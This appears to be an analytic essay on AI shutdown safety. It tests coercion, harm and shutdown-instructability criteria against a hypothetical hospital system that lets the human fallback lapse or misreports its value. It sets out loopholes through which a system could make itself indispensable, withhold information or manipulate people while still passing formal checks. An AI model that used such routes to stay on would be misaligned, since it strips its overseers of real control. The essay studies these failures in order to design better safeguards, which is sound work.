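Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, proposes that one party coerces another only if it changes the range of actions open to them and leaves them considerably worse off than in the baseline. Complying must also be better than refusing by at least some threshold, n:

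u(comply, avoid the consequence) − u(refuse, suffer the consequence) ≥ n

Here u is the victim's utility. A robber who demands "your money or your life" easily exceeds any reasonable threshold. Zimmerman is unsure about someone who demands $199 and threatens to throw ink on a $200 blazer.

In the hospital, complying means continuing and refusing means shutting down. With keep as the baseline, the figures are:

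| Case | Continuing under absorb | Shutting down under absorb | Margin | Loss compared with keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V is +4 | +4 | −8 | 12 | 0 |
| V is −6 | −6 | −8 | 2 | 6 |

The margin is largest in the good case, where the board would have continued anyway and loses nothing. In the bad case the board is 6 points worse off, but the margin is only 2. Absorb therefore coerces the board only if the threshold is 2 or lower. If the fallback had been worse, at −20, the margin would be 14 and the case for calling this coercion would be much stronger, yet the board would still continue and get −6.

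The result also depends on the baseline. Nozick considered two baselines, what normally happens and what morally ought to happen. In one of his examples, a slave-owner who beats a slave every day offers to skip a beating if the slave does an unpleasant task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. In another, a dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 also demands a task, which is a threat only compared with what normally happens. Nozick used whichever baseline the victim prefers.

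If manual skills normally fade when hospitals automate, a fallback of −8 is the normal course of events and absorb leaves the board no worse off, but if the hospital was entitled to a working fallback, the board is worse off. The board prefers the baseline with the working fallback, so that is the one that would apply under Nozick's rule. Zimmerman objects to building rights and wrongs into the definition, because people usually condemn coercion for taking away freedom. He argues that the relevant comparison can be what the victim could have done without the other party's proposal. Without the system, the pharmacists would presumably still be dispensing by hand, so the board is worse off by this comparison too.

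Zimmerman argues that an offer can also be coercive if the person making it actively prevents the other from being in a better situation. A second supplier that arrives after the lapse and offers the same poor service hasn't coerced the board, even if the board has to accept, because that supplier didn't remove the fallback. The system that cancelled the practice sessions is more plausibly coercive. A system that only failed to suggest them is harder to judge, because it is doubtful whether it actively prevented anything.

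*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) defines coercion formally in terms of capabilities, meaning what a person is really able to do and be. Q is the set of lives open to someone, given their resources, abilities and the society around them. One party coerces another by using force, or by threatening to replace the other person's Q with a set that person regards as worse, without an independent right to do so. The threat may be implicit, as when an older person knows that a relative will withdraw help if the older person refuses to have a monitoring device at home.

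Absorb does make the board's options worse. In the bad case, the best available outcome falls from 0 to −6. But no one has used force in the ordinary sense, and an implicit threat is hard to find when the board itself would be the one to stop the service. In London and Heidari's ransomware example, the victim's options also get worse before the victim chooses anything, but the ransomware then demands payment for restoring them. The hospital system makes no demand and has nothing to restore.

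Under their framework, absorb can still be impermissible without being coercion. An interaction is permissible only if, for each of the best lives previously open to a person, something at least as good remains. Absorb fails this condition in the bad case. It also comes close to what they call domination, where one party has enough power over the circumstances of another's choice to get the choice it wants, regardless of how that choice fits the other's values. Under absorb, the board continues whether the service is worth +4 or −6, and would continue at any value down to −8. Under improve, the board also continues in both cases, but only because the service has become better than the alternative. If the service got worse again, the board could still shut it down and get 0.

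The hospital's contract matters because of the requirement that the coercer has no right to impose the change. If the contract covered only dispensing, the supplier could say that the fallback was the hospital's responsibility, but it couldn't claim that the lapse was within its own discretion if the contract made it responsible for keeping the pharmacists in practice. A hospital can easily remove that defence by assigning the supplier this duty before the system is installed.

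## Testing for harm

The tests for incentive and intent gave the same result for absorb and improve because neither test uses the board's payoff. A test for harm starts from that payoff. Two formal definitions of harm from 2022 use structural equations, but they compare the board's payoff with different baselines.

### The counterfactual account

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, formalise what they describe as the most widely accepted philosophical definition: an action harms someone who would have been better off overall without it. Since "without it" is ambiguous, the analyst has to name a default action for comparison. In each case:

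harm = max(0, payoff under the default − actual payoff)

benefit = max(0, actual payoff − payoff under the default)

With keep as the default, absorb leaves the board no worse off when V is +4 and 6 worse off when V is −6. Its expected harm is therefore 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3, and it has no benefit. Misreport also has an expected harm of 3, while improve has no harm and an expected benefit of 0.5. This test separates absorb from improve, but not from misreport.

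Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in average payoff. Here that is 0 − 3 = −1 − 2. The averages therefore determine the net harm, but not the separate amounts of harm and benefit. Suppose a trial showed only that hospitals got +4 or −6 equally often under absorb, and +4 or 0 equally often under keep. If the hospitals at −6 would have got 0 under keep, the expected harm is 3. If they would have got +4, the expected harm is 5 and the expected benefit is 2. Both cases fit the trial results, but the equations rule out the second because V is the same under both policies.

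Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, regard this dependence on unobservable pairs of outcomes as a reason to use average payoffs alone. They also show that a rule based on how many people an action harms can rank options in a circle. In their invented example, strong antibiotics help at least as many tuberculosis patients as they harm, compared with no treatment. Weak antibiotics do the same compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. A hospital that judged successive software updates by such a rule could end up with a version it would have rejected as a direct replacement for the original. Net harm avoids this problem because it takes into account the size of each gain and loss, which the rule ignores.

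### The causal account

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compare the outcome with a default utility, d, which is a level of welfare and not an action. An action harms someone if:

- the person's utility is below d
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one

To measure the harm, as Beckers, Chockler and Halpern do in *Quantifying Harm* (2022), one takes the alternative that gives the largest value of

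max(0, min(d, payoff under the alternative) − actual payoff)

In their example, a restaurant bill is $100 and waiters expect a $20 tip. A customer who has only $5 and leaves all of it does not harm the waiter, because no better outcome was possible. A customer who has $30 and leaves $20 does not harm the waiter either, because the waiter had no reason to expect more than $20.

For absorb, a default of 0 gives a harm of 6 when V is −6 and none when V is +4, so the expected harm is again 3. The system could have chosen improve, which would have given the board +1, but the default caps the comparison at 0. If the board could expect only −1, the expected harm would be 2.5, and if it could expect no more than −6, there would be none.

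The two accounts differ more clearly in an example that both groups discuss. Half the people with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive.

| | Harmed by treatment 1 | Harmed by treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual account, default of no treatment | 0% | 10% |
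| Causal account, default of being cured | 16% | 20% |

On the counterfactual account, treatment 2 harms only the patients who would have survived untreated, while on the causal account it harms everyone it kills. The causal account also implies that treatment 1 harms patients who die but would have survived with treatment 2. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is "no treatment", a doctor who never treats anyone never counts as harming them. Richens and colleagues answer that the analyst can choose another default, and that people usually call a medicine harmful because it is worse than no treatment, not because a better medicine exists.

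### When the fallback would have lapsed anyway

Suppose that if the system had kept the practice sessions going, the hospital's finance office would soon have cancelled them. K would then have fallen to −8 under keep as well, and the board would have got −6 in the bad case under either policy, so on the basic counterfactual account, absorb did no harm.

In a standard example of what philosophers call pre-emption, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, but the heart attack still seems to have harmed him. Beckers and colleagues get this result with a definition of causation that lets the analyst hold some actual facts fixed. If the analyst removes the heart attack but holds fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

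The hospital's finance office did not cancel anything, because the system had already done so. With that held fixed, the board would have had its fallback under keep and got 0 in the bad case, so absorb still has an expected harm of 3.

Richens and colleagues can reach the same figure by measuring harm along selected causal paths. Leaving out the path from the system's conduct through the finance office's decision gives the direct harm. They think people sometimes want to measure the direct harm and sometimes the total. A thief who steals $1 and so deters a second thief from stealing $2 seems to have harmed the victim, but someone who shoots a captive to spare them death by torture arguably has not harmed the captive. The two cases have the same causal structure, so no single formula applied to that structure can give both answers.

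Beckers and colleagues reply that this gives the modeller too much freedom, since the definition does not determine which paths to leave out. Their own definition has the opposite weakness, because it allows any fact to be held fixed. In a counterexample from Richens and colleagues, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. Had the officer tried, a different sniper would have shot the soldier. The soldier would have died either way, but if we hold fixed that the second sniper did not fire, the officer's inaction counts as harming him.

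The accounts can also give different results when someone else compensates for the loss. Suppose a health authority gives the hospital a grant of 6 whenever absorb leaves it at −6. With d at 0, there is no harm under the causal account, because the board's payoff is no longer below the default. The direct harm, which excludes the path through the grant, is still 6.

Total harm seems the right measure for compensation, since a hospital that was about to lose its fallback anyway, or that has already got its money back, has no net loss. Direct harm is a better measure for deciding whether to trust the system, because the finance office's plans don't help predict how the system will treat the hospital's other alternatives.

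### Choosing the baseline

The verdict on absorb depends even more on the baseline. Earlier, a hospital that declined the system got 0. Suppose instead that it would have had to hire extra pharmacists and got −1 in every case. Absorb is then 5 better than declining when V is +4 and 5 worse when V is −6, so harm and benefit are both 2.5 and cancel out. The table gives the counterfactual figures for this and other baselines.

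| Baseline | Baseline payoff, good case | Baseline payoff, bad case | Expected harm | Expected benefit | Net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Keep | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The fallback would have declined to −3 anyway | 4 | −3 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Never adopted, worth 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Never adopted, worth −1 | −1 | −1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Absorb is standard practice | 4 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

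The never-adopted baseline suits a board that wants to know whether buying the system was a good decision, much as a placebo helps a drug trial show whether a medicine works. But it is poor for judging absorb, because it lets the benefits of the system's good service offset the damage from the lapse. By this measure, a supplier whose service was good enough could let any fallback disappear without causing net harm.

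Keep is better for judging the system's conduct, since it takes the purchase as given and changes only what the system did afterwards. It assumes that the system could have preserved the fallback, which a supplier might dispute. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a fence to avoid a worse crash and injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer had given the car only two options, to hit the fence or to do nothing. Bob says that it should also have been able to alert him. Similarly, a supplier could build a dispensing system that cannot schedule practice sessions and then argue that keep was never available. In that case the analyst should ask whether the supplier's design harmed the hospital.

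With improve as the baseline, even keep has an expected harm of 0.5. This counts every missed improvement as harm, whereas people usually distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. Both groups discuss a man who decides not to give a friend some golf clubs. The friend would have been happier with the clubs but had no claim to them. If the friend had paid a shop for the clubs, the shop would cause harm by withholding them. Improve is therefore a reasonable baseline only if the supplier had promised to improve the service.

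Richens and colleagues suggest standard clinical practice as the natural comparison for a negligent doctor. If standard practice is also the baseline for absorb, and most suppliers let fallbacks lapse, absorb could never count as harmful. Nozick's baseline of what normally happens has the same result. Beckers and colleagues raise a related objection, using the example of a doctor who follows the guidelines and gives a patient a medicine that causes a rare allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that this shows only that an action is no worse than itself, and that the analyst should pick another default to find out whether the medicine was harmful. The same reply works for absorb, but it leaves the analyst to judge which baseline to use.

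Researchers who study changes in preferences have tried to avoid that judgement by looking for a natural baseline. The crudest baseline is a person's initial preferences, which makes every change suspect, even when someone learns something from the news. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues instead estimate how users' preferences would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random, which approximates having no recommender. They treat these "natural shifts" as safe and penalise a system for departing from them. In simulations, the penalised recommender stayed closer to these shifts and still kept users engaged. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete, so the method will also penalise some harmless systems.

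For the hospital, a natural-shift baseline would be the fallback's likely condition without the system's influence. If pharmacists were retiring and K would have declined to −3 anyway, the expected harm of absorb falls to 1.5. This is fairer to the supplier than comparing the fallback with its condition on the day of installation. But "without the system's influence" could mean no automation, an older machine or a competitor's product, and pharmacists' skills might fade with either of the last two. In their 2023 review, Carroll and colleagues raise the same difficulty for recommenders, and add that the natural course of events may be bad, for instance if users would have become more polarised without the recommender.

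In one respect, harm is easier to test for in the hospital case than in the recommender case. A system that changes someone's preferences also changes the standard by which that person judges the result. When the fallback lapses, the board's standard does not change, so the board can judge −8 to be worse than −3 both before and after the lapse.

"Keep" therefore seems the right starting point for a complaint about "absorb", adjusted for any decline that would have happened whatever the system did. The board can make this easier to defend by recording the fallback's condition when it installs the system.

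### No net harm, but no way to stop

Suppose the lapse also saves the hospital 3 whenever the system runs, because it no longer pays for practice sessions. Under absorb, the board gets 4 + 3 = 7 in the good case and −6 + 3 = −3 in the bad case. The average is 2, the same as under keep. Expected harm and expected benefit are both 1.5, so the net harm is zero. The board would still be worse off shutting the system down, which would bring −8.

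But a board might care more about losses than about equal gains. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the harm rate, the proportion of cases in which someone ends up worse off, from the size of the loss. Here the harm rate is still one half. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ times the harm, from the payoff. Absorb then scores 2 − 1.5λ and keep scores 2, so a decision-maker with any aversion to harm would choose keep.

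But this precaution also fails if the saving is larger. If the lapse saves 6, the board gets 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad case. It is never worse off than under keep, so there is no harm and no penalty for any value of λ. A harm-averse decision-maker would now choose absorb, even though shutting the system down would still bring −8.

| Policy | Average payoff | Expected harm compared with keep | Net harm | Payoff from shutdown |
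|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 2 | – | – | 0 |
| Absorb, no saving | −1 | 3 | 3 | −8 |
| Absorb, saving 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | −8 |
| Absorb, saving 6 | 5 | 0 | −3 | −8 |

Harm to the board's welfare is therefore different from loss of control. Harm depends on how well off the board is in the cases the model includes, while loss of control depends on how bad things would have to get before the board would stop the system. Under keep, the board stops the system when running it is worth less than 0. Under absorb, the board stops it only when running it is worth less than −8, whatever the saving.

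Loss of control becomes a loss of welfare when something happens that the model left out. Suppose the saving is 3 and the service later becomes worse by 4 in both cases. Under keep, the board gets 0 in the good case, whether or not it continues, and 0 in the bad case by shutting the system down. Under absorb, it continues in both cases and gets 3 in the good case and −7 in the bad case, for an average of −2. An analyst who had included this decline would have found a net harm of 2, so the reliability of a finding of no harm depends on how fully the analyst has accounted for what might go wrong.

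The result also depends on whose payoffs the model includes. If the hospital saves 3 by paying its pharmacists less, some of that saving is a loss to the pharmacists, which U does not include. Beckers and colleagues suggest summing the harm to each person and adding a penalty if one identifiable group bears much more than the average. By that measure, the lapse could be harmful even though the board breaks even.

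### Whether losing an option is itself a harm

One reply is that the board has been harmed whatever it saved, because it can no longer refuse the system on acceptable terms. Carroll and colleagues mention a similar argument about organ donation. Registering people as donors unless they opt out greatly increases the number of donors, largely because people don't bother to change the default. One can argue that this harms people by overriding their autonomy, even though the result may be good. The argument seems stronger for absorb, because the board would have to accept −8 to refuse the system, while people can opt out of organ donation by filling in a form.

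The hospital's utility node, as currently defined, cannot represent this harm because K affects U only when the system is off. A modeller would have to let K affect U even when nobody uses the fallback. Richens and colleagues allow something like this, since a person's utility in their framework can depend on the action taken as well as its outcome.

The simplest change is to subtract an amount, w, whenever the fallback has lapsed. With the saving of 3, absorb then averages 2 − w, and its net harm is w. With the saving of 6, it does net harm only if w is more than 3. The result depends on the value the modeller put on the option, so the formula cannot settle a dispute between a board that values its independence highly and a supplier who thinks the board should care only about results.

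Choosing w is not the only difficulty:

- The deduction has to depend on K itself and not on the gap between V and K. Better service also widens that gap, so the model would otherwise treat improve as a harm to autonomy.
- If the board knowingly agreed to give up the fallback in return for the saving, it used its autonomy, so U should also depend on whether the board consented.
- A fallback is valuable partly because the service may get worse. If the model already includes that possibility, w should cover only the value of being free to refuse, or the model will count the same loss twice.

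None of this would change the earlier findings on incentive and intent, because U still has no arrow to the system's reward. It also would not change the board's decision in the bad case, because once the fallback is gone, the board loses w whether it continues or stops.

Autonomy can also be represented without giving it a numerical value. Carey and Everitt call a policy non-obstructive if, for each of a range of values the human might come to have and the requests that go with them, the human does at least as well under the policy as if the system were shut down. Unlike U, this test takes into account whether the board would still get its way if it wanted something else. Suppose the board came to prefer human dispensing, so that running the system was worth 4 less to it. With the saving of 3, the board would average −2 under absorb and 0 under keep, the same as when the service became worse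 by 4.

Absorb still passes the test, because it is compared with shutting the system down after the fallback has gone, and −2 is better than −8. Like V − K, this comparison gives a better result as the fallback deteriorates. To detect the loss, an analyst would have to compare the board's prospects under absorb and keep across the same range of values, or set a minimum for the shutdown payoff, as Carey and Everitt do with their separate condition of caution.

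## Testing whether the overseer can still afford to shut the system down

Carey and Everitt set three conditions for a system that people can reliably switch off, and they call a system that meets all three *shutdown instructable*. One condition is a minimum for the shutdown payoff. None of the conditions refers to the system's reward or intentions or requires a comparison with another policy.

- Obedience: if the overseer requested shutdown, the system would certainly stop.
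  P(S = off | do(H = shut down)) = 1
- Vigilance: the overseer requests shutdown whenever, on the information available, stopping would be better.
  If 𝔼[U | pa_H] < 𝔼[U_off | pa_H], then H = shut down
- Caution: stopping would leave the overseer, on average, no worse off than a neutral level of 0.
  𝔼[U_off] ≥ 0

Here pa_H is what the overseer can observe when making the request, and U_off is the payoff the overseer would get if someone forced the system off. Every average assumes the system's actual policy.

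The formula for obedience also covers requests that the overseer never makes. This matters under absorb, where the board has no fallback and so never requests shutdown. Carey and Everitt define a weaker form of obedience that covers only requests that occur. Under absorb, a system would meet this weaker form even if it had secretly disconnected its off switch.

Vigilance depends on real consequences, not on what the overseer believes. A deceived board can make the request its beliefs support and still fail the condition. The condition allows unnecessary requests, so an overseer who always asks for shutdown counts as vigilant.

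Obedience and vigilance are not enough, because a system can make vigilance easier to satisfy by making shutdown worse. For example, consider a board that never requests shutdown. If the system keeps the fallback, the board fails vigilance, because in the bad case continuing brings −6 and stopping would bring 0. Once the fallback has lapsed, stopping would bring −8, so the board counts as vigilant even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Carey and Everitt added the caution condition to rule this out.

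### Why the three conditions guarantee a benefit

Carey and Everitt call a policy beneficial if the overseer's average payoff is at least neutral, and they prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, writes out the inequalities in full. The proof divides everything the overseer might observe into two groups:

- If stopping would be better, a vigilant overseer asks for it and an obedient system stops. The overseer gets the shutdown payoff.
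- If stopping would not be better, the overseer gets at least the shutdown payoff, whether or not the system stops.

Averaging over both groups gives 𝔼[U] ≥ 𝔼[U_off]. Caution adds that 𝔼[U_off] ≥ 0, so 𝔼[U] ≥ 0.

Under keep, the board's average payoff is 2 and the shutdown payoff is 0, so both steps hold. Under absorb, the average payoff is −1 and the shutdown payoff is −8. The first step holds because −1 is at least −8, but the second fails because −8 is below 0. Without caution, a vigilant board with an obedient system is guaranteed only to do no worse on average than if it shut the system down, however bad shutdown has become.

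### The four policies

In the hospital, the switch cuts the power directly, so all four policies satisfy obedience. They also all satisfy vigilance in the good case, and the table shows the bad case.

| Policy | Vigilance in the bad case | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Pass: the board stops the system, because 0 is better than −6 | Pass: 0 |
| Absorb | Pass: the board continues, because −6 is better than −8 | Fail: −8 |
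| Misreport | Fail: the board continues at −6, although stopping would bring 0 | Pass: 0 |
| Improve | Pass: the board continues, because +1 is better than 0 | Pass: 0 |

Absorb fails only caution, misreport fails only vigilance, and the two harmless policies pass everything. Together, the two conditions separate changed options from changed beliefs more cleanly than any of the other causal tests. Caution forces the system off, so its result depends only on K, not on the board's beliefs or request. Vigilance compares the real values of continuing and stopping. When the fallback really lapses, the correct request changes too, so a board that responds correctly to the loss still passes.

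The separation also holds in cases where the earlier tests failed. A system that improved its service while letting the fallback lapse had no control incentive on K, but it fails caution at −8. So does the version of absorb that saved the hospital 6 and did the board no harm. The verdict doesn't depend on whether the board knows about the lapse. A board that hadn't noticed it would shut the system down in the bad case and get −8. That request is consistent with vigilance, but the system still fails caution.

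Caution applies even to a system that doesn't aim to stay on. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) discusses giving an AI system the top objective of shutting itself down, while a sandbox prevents it from succeeding. People might come to depend on the system's work, and it might then find a way to shut itself down. The system has no incentive to discourage a shutdown request, but it fails caution once people can't cope without it.

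A failure of vigilance is harder to interpret, because Carey and Everitt define shutdown instructability as a joint property of a system and a particular human. A board that never looks at V can fail vigilance under keep even if the system has done nothing wrong. An auditor who finds a failure still has to determine whether the system misled the board or the board wasn't paying attention.

Passing all three conditions doesn't rule out manipulation either. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. If the cure outweighs the manipulation, a vigilant human has no reason to request shutdown. The conditions test whether people keep control over shutdown, so a system can pass while improperly influencing people in other matters.

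Paraphrasing the conditions in words can change the verdict on absorb. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes vigilance as ensuring a shutdown command whenever the expected utility of not shutting down is negative, and Carey and Everitt use similar words in one place. By that wording, the board under absorb would fail vigilance, because leaving the system on gives −6, and it could pass only by shutting the system down, which gives −8. The formula compares −6 with −8 instead of with 0, so it doesn't require the board to make itself worse off.

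### Non-obstruction

Carey and Everitt's non-obstruction test requires 𝔼[U] ≥ 𝔼[U_off] under each set of values that the human might come to have. With the board's present values, the figures are:

| Policy | Average payoff | Average payoff if forced off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Absorb | −1 | −8 | +7 |
| Misreport | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Improve | 2.5 | 0 | +2.5 |

Absorb passes by the widest margin because the lapse has made the alternative so bad. It also passed earlier, when the board came to prefer human dispensing.

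As long as the board stays vigilant, no other change of values would make absorb obstructive. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance, and absorb meets both conditions. To prove that both conditions are necessary, they take a policy that fails one of them and construct new values that penalize the failure (for example, running on after a request to stop) so heavily that shutdown is better than the policy. They acknowledge that an indispensable system can be non-obstructive, because non-obstruction doesn't require caution.

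The non-obstruction test is more useful against a system that overrules people for their own good. In Carey and Everitt's main example, a user is equally likely to value or dislike talking to a chatbot. The chatbot manipulates the user into making the wrong request and then does the opposite, so it stops when the user would want it to. The user's average payoff is 1/2, the same as with an honest and obedient chatbot. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, they would get −1 from the manipulative chatbot and 0 from shutting it down. The test detects this loss of control, which the user's original payoff doesn't show.

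Comparing absorb with never having installed the system wouldn't reliably expose it, because savings can offset the damage from the lapse, as in the test for harm. Setting a minimum for the shutdown payoff avoids this problem, because savings that the hospital gets only while the system runs can't raise K.

### Choosing the neutral level

Carey and Everitt point out that setting the neutral level at 0 loses no generality, because a modeller can shift any utility scale up or down. But someone still has to decide which real situation counts as 0. In the hospital, 0 is the board's utility when pharmacists dispense by hand as well as they did at the start. If the supplier persuaded the board that "neutral" meant a day of chaos in the pharmacy, worth −8, absorb would count as cautious. The proof would still hold, but it would guarantee only that the board's average utility was at least −8.

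The verdicts in the hospital case don't require a precise neutral level. At any level above −8 and no higher than 0, *keep* passes and *absorb* fails. At a level above 0, *keep* and *improve* fail too, since neither makes the fallback better than it was.

Caution also limits the level of the shutdown payoff but not how far it falls. Suppose the pharmacists' manual service is initially worth 5, and the board installs a system equally likely to be worth +4 or −6. The board would shut the system down in both cases and get 5. If the system then let the manual service decline to 0, the board would keep the system on when it is worth +4 and get 2 on average. The system has raised its chance of staying on from 0 to 0.5 and the board has lost 3 on average, yet all three conditions still hold.

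The test can also wrongly fail a system that has not made the fallback worse. If the fallback was already worth only −3 when the system arrived, keep fails caution although the system has changed nothing. A system that raised the fallback from −8 to −3 would also fail.

A board can correct both errors by setting the neutral level at the value its fallback had on the day of installation. Caution then becomes a test of whether the system has made shutdown worse. As with the test for harm, the fallback might have declined for reasons unrelated to the system. The board would have to lower the neutral level to allow for such a decline, or accept that a supplier might fail the test through no fault of its own.

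### A fallback that fails when the hospital needs it

Caution constrains the average shutdown payoff, so a good fallback in one case can offset a bad one in another. Suppose V is +8 or −6 with equal chance. The system keeps the pharmacists very well practised at ordinary prescriptions but lets them forget how to handle unusual ones. Shutdown is then worth +7 in the good case, when the board doesn't need it, and −7 in the bad case.

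| | Good case | Bad case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of continuing, V | +8 | −6 | 1 |
| Shutdown payoff, K | +7 | −7 | 0 |
| Board's payoff with this fallback | +8 | −6 | 1 |
| Board's payoff with K at 0 in both cases | +8 | 0 | 4 |

Caution holds because the average shutdown payoff is 0, and vigilance holds because the board is right to continue in both cases. The system would stop if the board asked, but the board never asks. The board's average payoff is 1, which is consistent with the theorem, but it would have been 4 with an intact fallback.

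This loophole exists exactly when V averages at least 0, because staying on in every case requires K to be no higher than V in each one, and caution requires K to average at least 0. With the original values of +4 and −6, V averages −1, so no fallback could both keep the system on in every case and satisfy caution. The three conditions therefore prevent a system that is bad on average from making itself permanent, but not one that is good on average and sometimes terrible.

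A system can get the same result by withholding information. Suppose V is again +8 or −6 and the fallback is intact, but the system keeps the board from seeing V. The board can compare only the average value of continuing, 1, with the shutdown payoff of 0, so it always continues and averages 1 instead of the 4 it would average if it could see V. Vigilance still holds because the formula evaluates the board's request using only the information the board has. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withheld information. This example shows that the claim is too strong, because such an agent can avoid shutdown by withholding information as long as the overseer's average payoff stays at or above neutral.

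A stricter version of caution would require a neutral shutdown payoff for everything the overseer might observe:

𝔼[U_off | pa_H] ≥ 0

The uneven fallback fails this stricter version, with a value of −7. If a system passes, the original proof, applied to each observation separately, shows that the overseer would expect at least a neutral payoff whatever they observed. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* summarises caution as shutdown never being harmful, which seems to describe something like this version. But the stricter version can fail a blameless system. In a severe flu epidemic, even well-practised pharmacists might fall behind, and shutdown would be worth less than 0 whatever the system had done. The stricter version also doesn't detect withheld information, since the fallback in that example is sound.

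Carey and Everitt suggest another way to take bad cases seriously, by building any risk aversion into the utility function. If the board counted every loss double, V would be +8 or −12 and would average −2. The uneven fallback would then be +7 or −14, average −3.5, and fail caution. This works only if the analyst knows how much the board dislikes a loss.

### Measuring the shutdown payoff

Vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility function, which Carey and Everitt regard as a serious obstacle to building a system that satisfies both conditions. If designers knew the function, they could train the system to maximise it, and instructions would be much less useful. Designers want a shutdown switch partly because they may get people's values wrong.

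The obstacle is smaller for someone judging an existing system. Caution requires only the board's average payoff after a shutdown and whether that is above or below neutral, not its payoff in every possible situation. A day of dispensing by hand would give a rough answer, but it may miss problems that build up over weeks, such as staff exhaustion. An exercise on an ordinary day would also miss how unevenly the fallback works, so the pharmacists need to practise with unusual prescriptions too.

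The result also depends on what counts as shutting down. Carey and Everitt observe that cutting the power may be dangerous if a system runs, say, an electricity network, and that ideally a system would return control to people responsibly. Suppose an immediate power cut in the hospital is worth −8, but a two-month handover, during which the pharmacists retrain, is worth −2. Absorb fails caution either way, but the handover does less damage. It also keeps the system running for two more months, and a system that aimed to keep running could prolong it. A hospital that relies on a handover should therefore fix its length in advance and keep the power switch as well.

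Some researchers measure people's power so that they don't need to know people's actual values. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) bases its measure on people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, because their actual goals change and are hard to identify. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) combines such measures across many people and over time. A measure of this kind could register the lapse even if the board didn't currently want to stop the system, because "dispense safely without the system" would no longer be an attainable goal. But the money saved might make other goals attainable, so the total could still rise. Caution depends only on what would happen after a shutdown, so gains elsewhere can't offset the loss.

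### Whether a working switch is enough

A system is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off and doesn't try to stop them. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, objects that Carey and Everitt's approach needs an explicit measure of human utility, which makes it hard to use. Nayebi instead gives the system five separate objectives, weighted so that those higher on the list take priority:

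1. defer to the human
2. keep the off switch within reach
3. tell the truth
4. avoid large or irreversible effects
5. do the task

Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, the best policy meets a standard set of corrigibility criteria. But the criteria put few limits on what happens after a shutdown. The off switch counts as functional if an "off" command from the human leads to a shutdown state, and every state that follows such a command counts as one. This includes a state in which nobody at the hospital can dispense drugs. Absorb leaves the switch functional, and a system that reports the lapse honestly also meets the truth-telling objective.

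One of Nayebi's own examples, which shows that corrigibility doesn't guarantee a benefit, also confirms that a working off switch can satisfy the criteria even when using it would be ruinous. In this one-step game, the system yields a payoff of −2 whenever it acts and −1 whenever it is off, and a careless overseer always lets it act. The system's policy is fully corrigible. The argument for corrigibility doesn't depend on the −1, so it would still hold if the shutdown payoff were −8.

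The objective of avoiding large effects might penalize the lapse, depending on what the designer chooses to monitor. Its penalty is the average change across a list of auxiliary measures. Nayebi's examples are whether the system can still reach a shutdown state and whether the power supply is intact. Absorb changes neither, so the penalty with those measures is 0. If one of four measures was whether the pharmacists could dispense by hand, the lapse would change it from 1 to 0 and the penalty would be 1/4. Nayebi's proofs don't require a particular list, so they don't guarantee that the list includes the fallback.

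Nayebi also extends the framework to many steps and adds a "control meter" that runs from 0, full human control, to 1. The designer decides how much each action raises the meter, and a corrigible system may not raise it more than doing nothing would. Cancelling practice sessions breaks this rule only if the designer has marked cancellation as a threat to control. If the sessions happen only when the system schedules them, the rule permits the system to let the fallback lapse by doing nothing.

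Nayebi suggests penalising a late shutdown by multiplying its payoff by 1 minus the meter reading. This works when the payoff is positive but not when it is negative. With the meter at 0.5, the hospital's −8 becomes −4, which understates the damage by half. An intact fallback worth 0 stays at 0 at any meter reading.

Nayebi does use caution to prove that a corrigible system benefits people, but applies it only to the starting state. The average payoff from an immediate shutdown must be at least neutral before the system has done anything. The hospital meets this condition because K is 0 on the first day, and it still meets it after the fallback has gone because the condition doesn't cover later states. Carey and Everitt calculate the shutdown payoff under the policy the system follows, which is why their version detects the loss of the fallback.

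*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives a simpler statement of what designers should aim for. In specified circumstances, an agent should shut down on request and not try to prevent shutdown requests. Otherwise, it should pursue its goals competently. Thorstad deliberately leaves out some older requirements, such as not deceiving programmers and repairing broken safety measures. The restatement also doesn't mention what the overseer would lose by shutting the agent down.

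The verdict on absorb therefore depends on the word "try", and the results match the intent test's. A system fails if it lets the fallback lapse in order to stay on, but passes if it does so only to save money. It also seems to fail if it improves its service in order to stay on.

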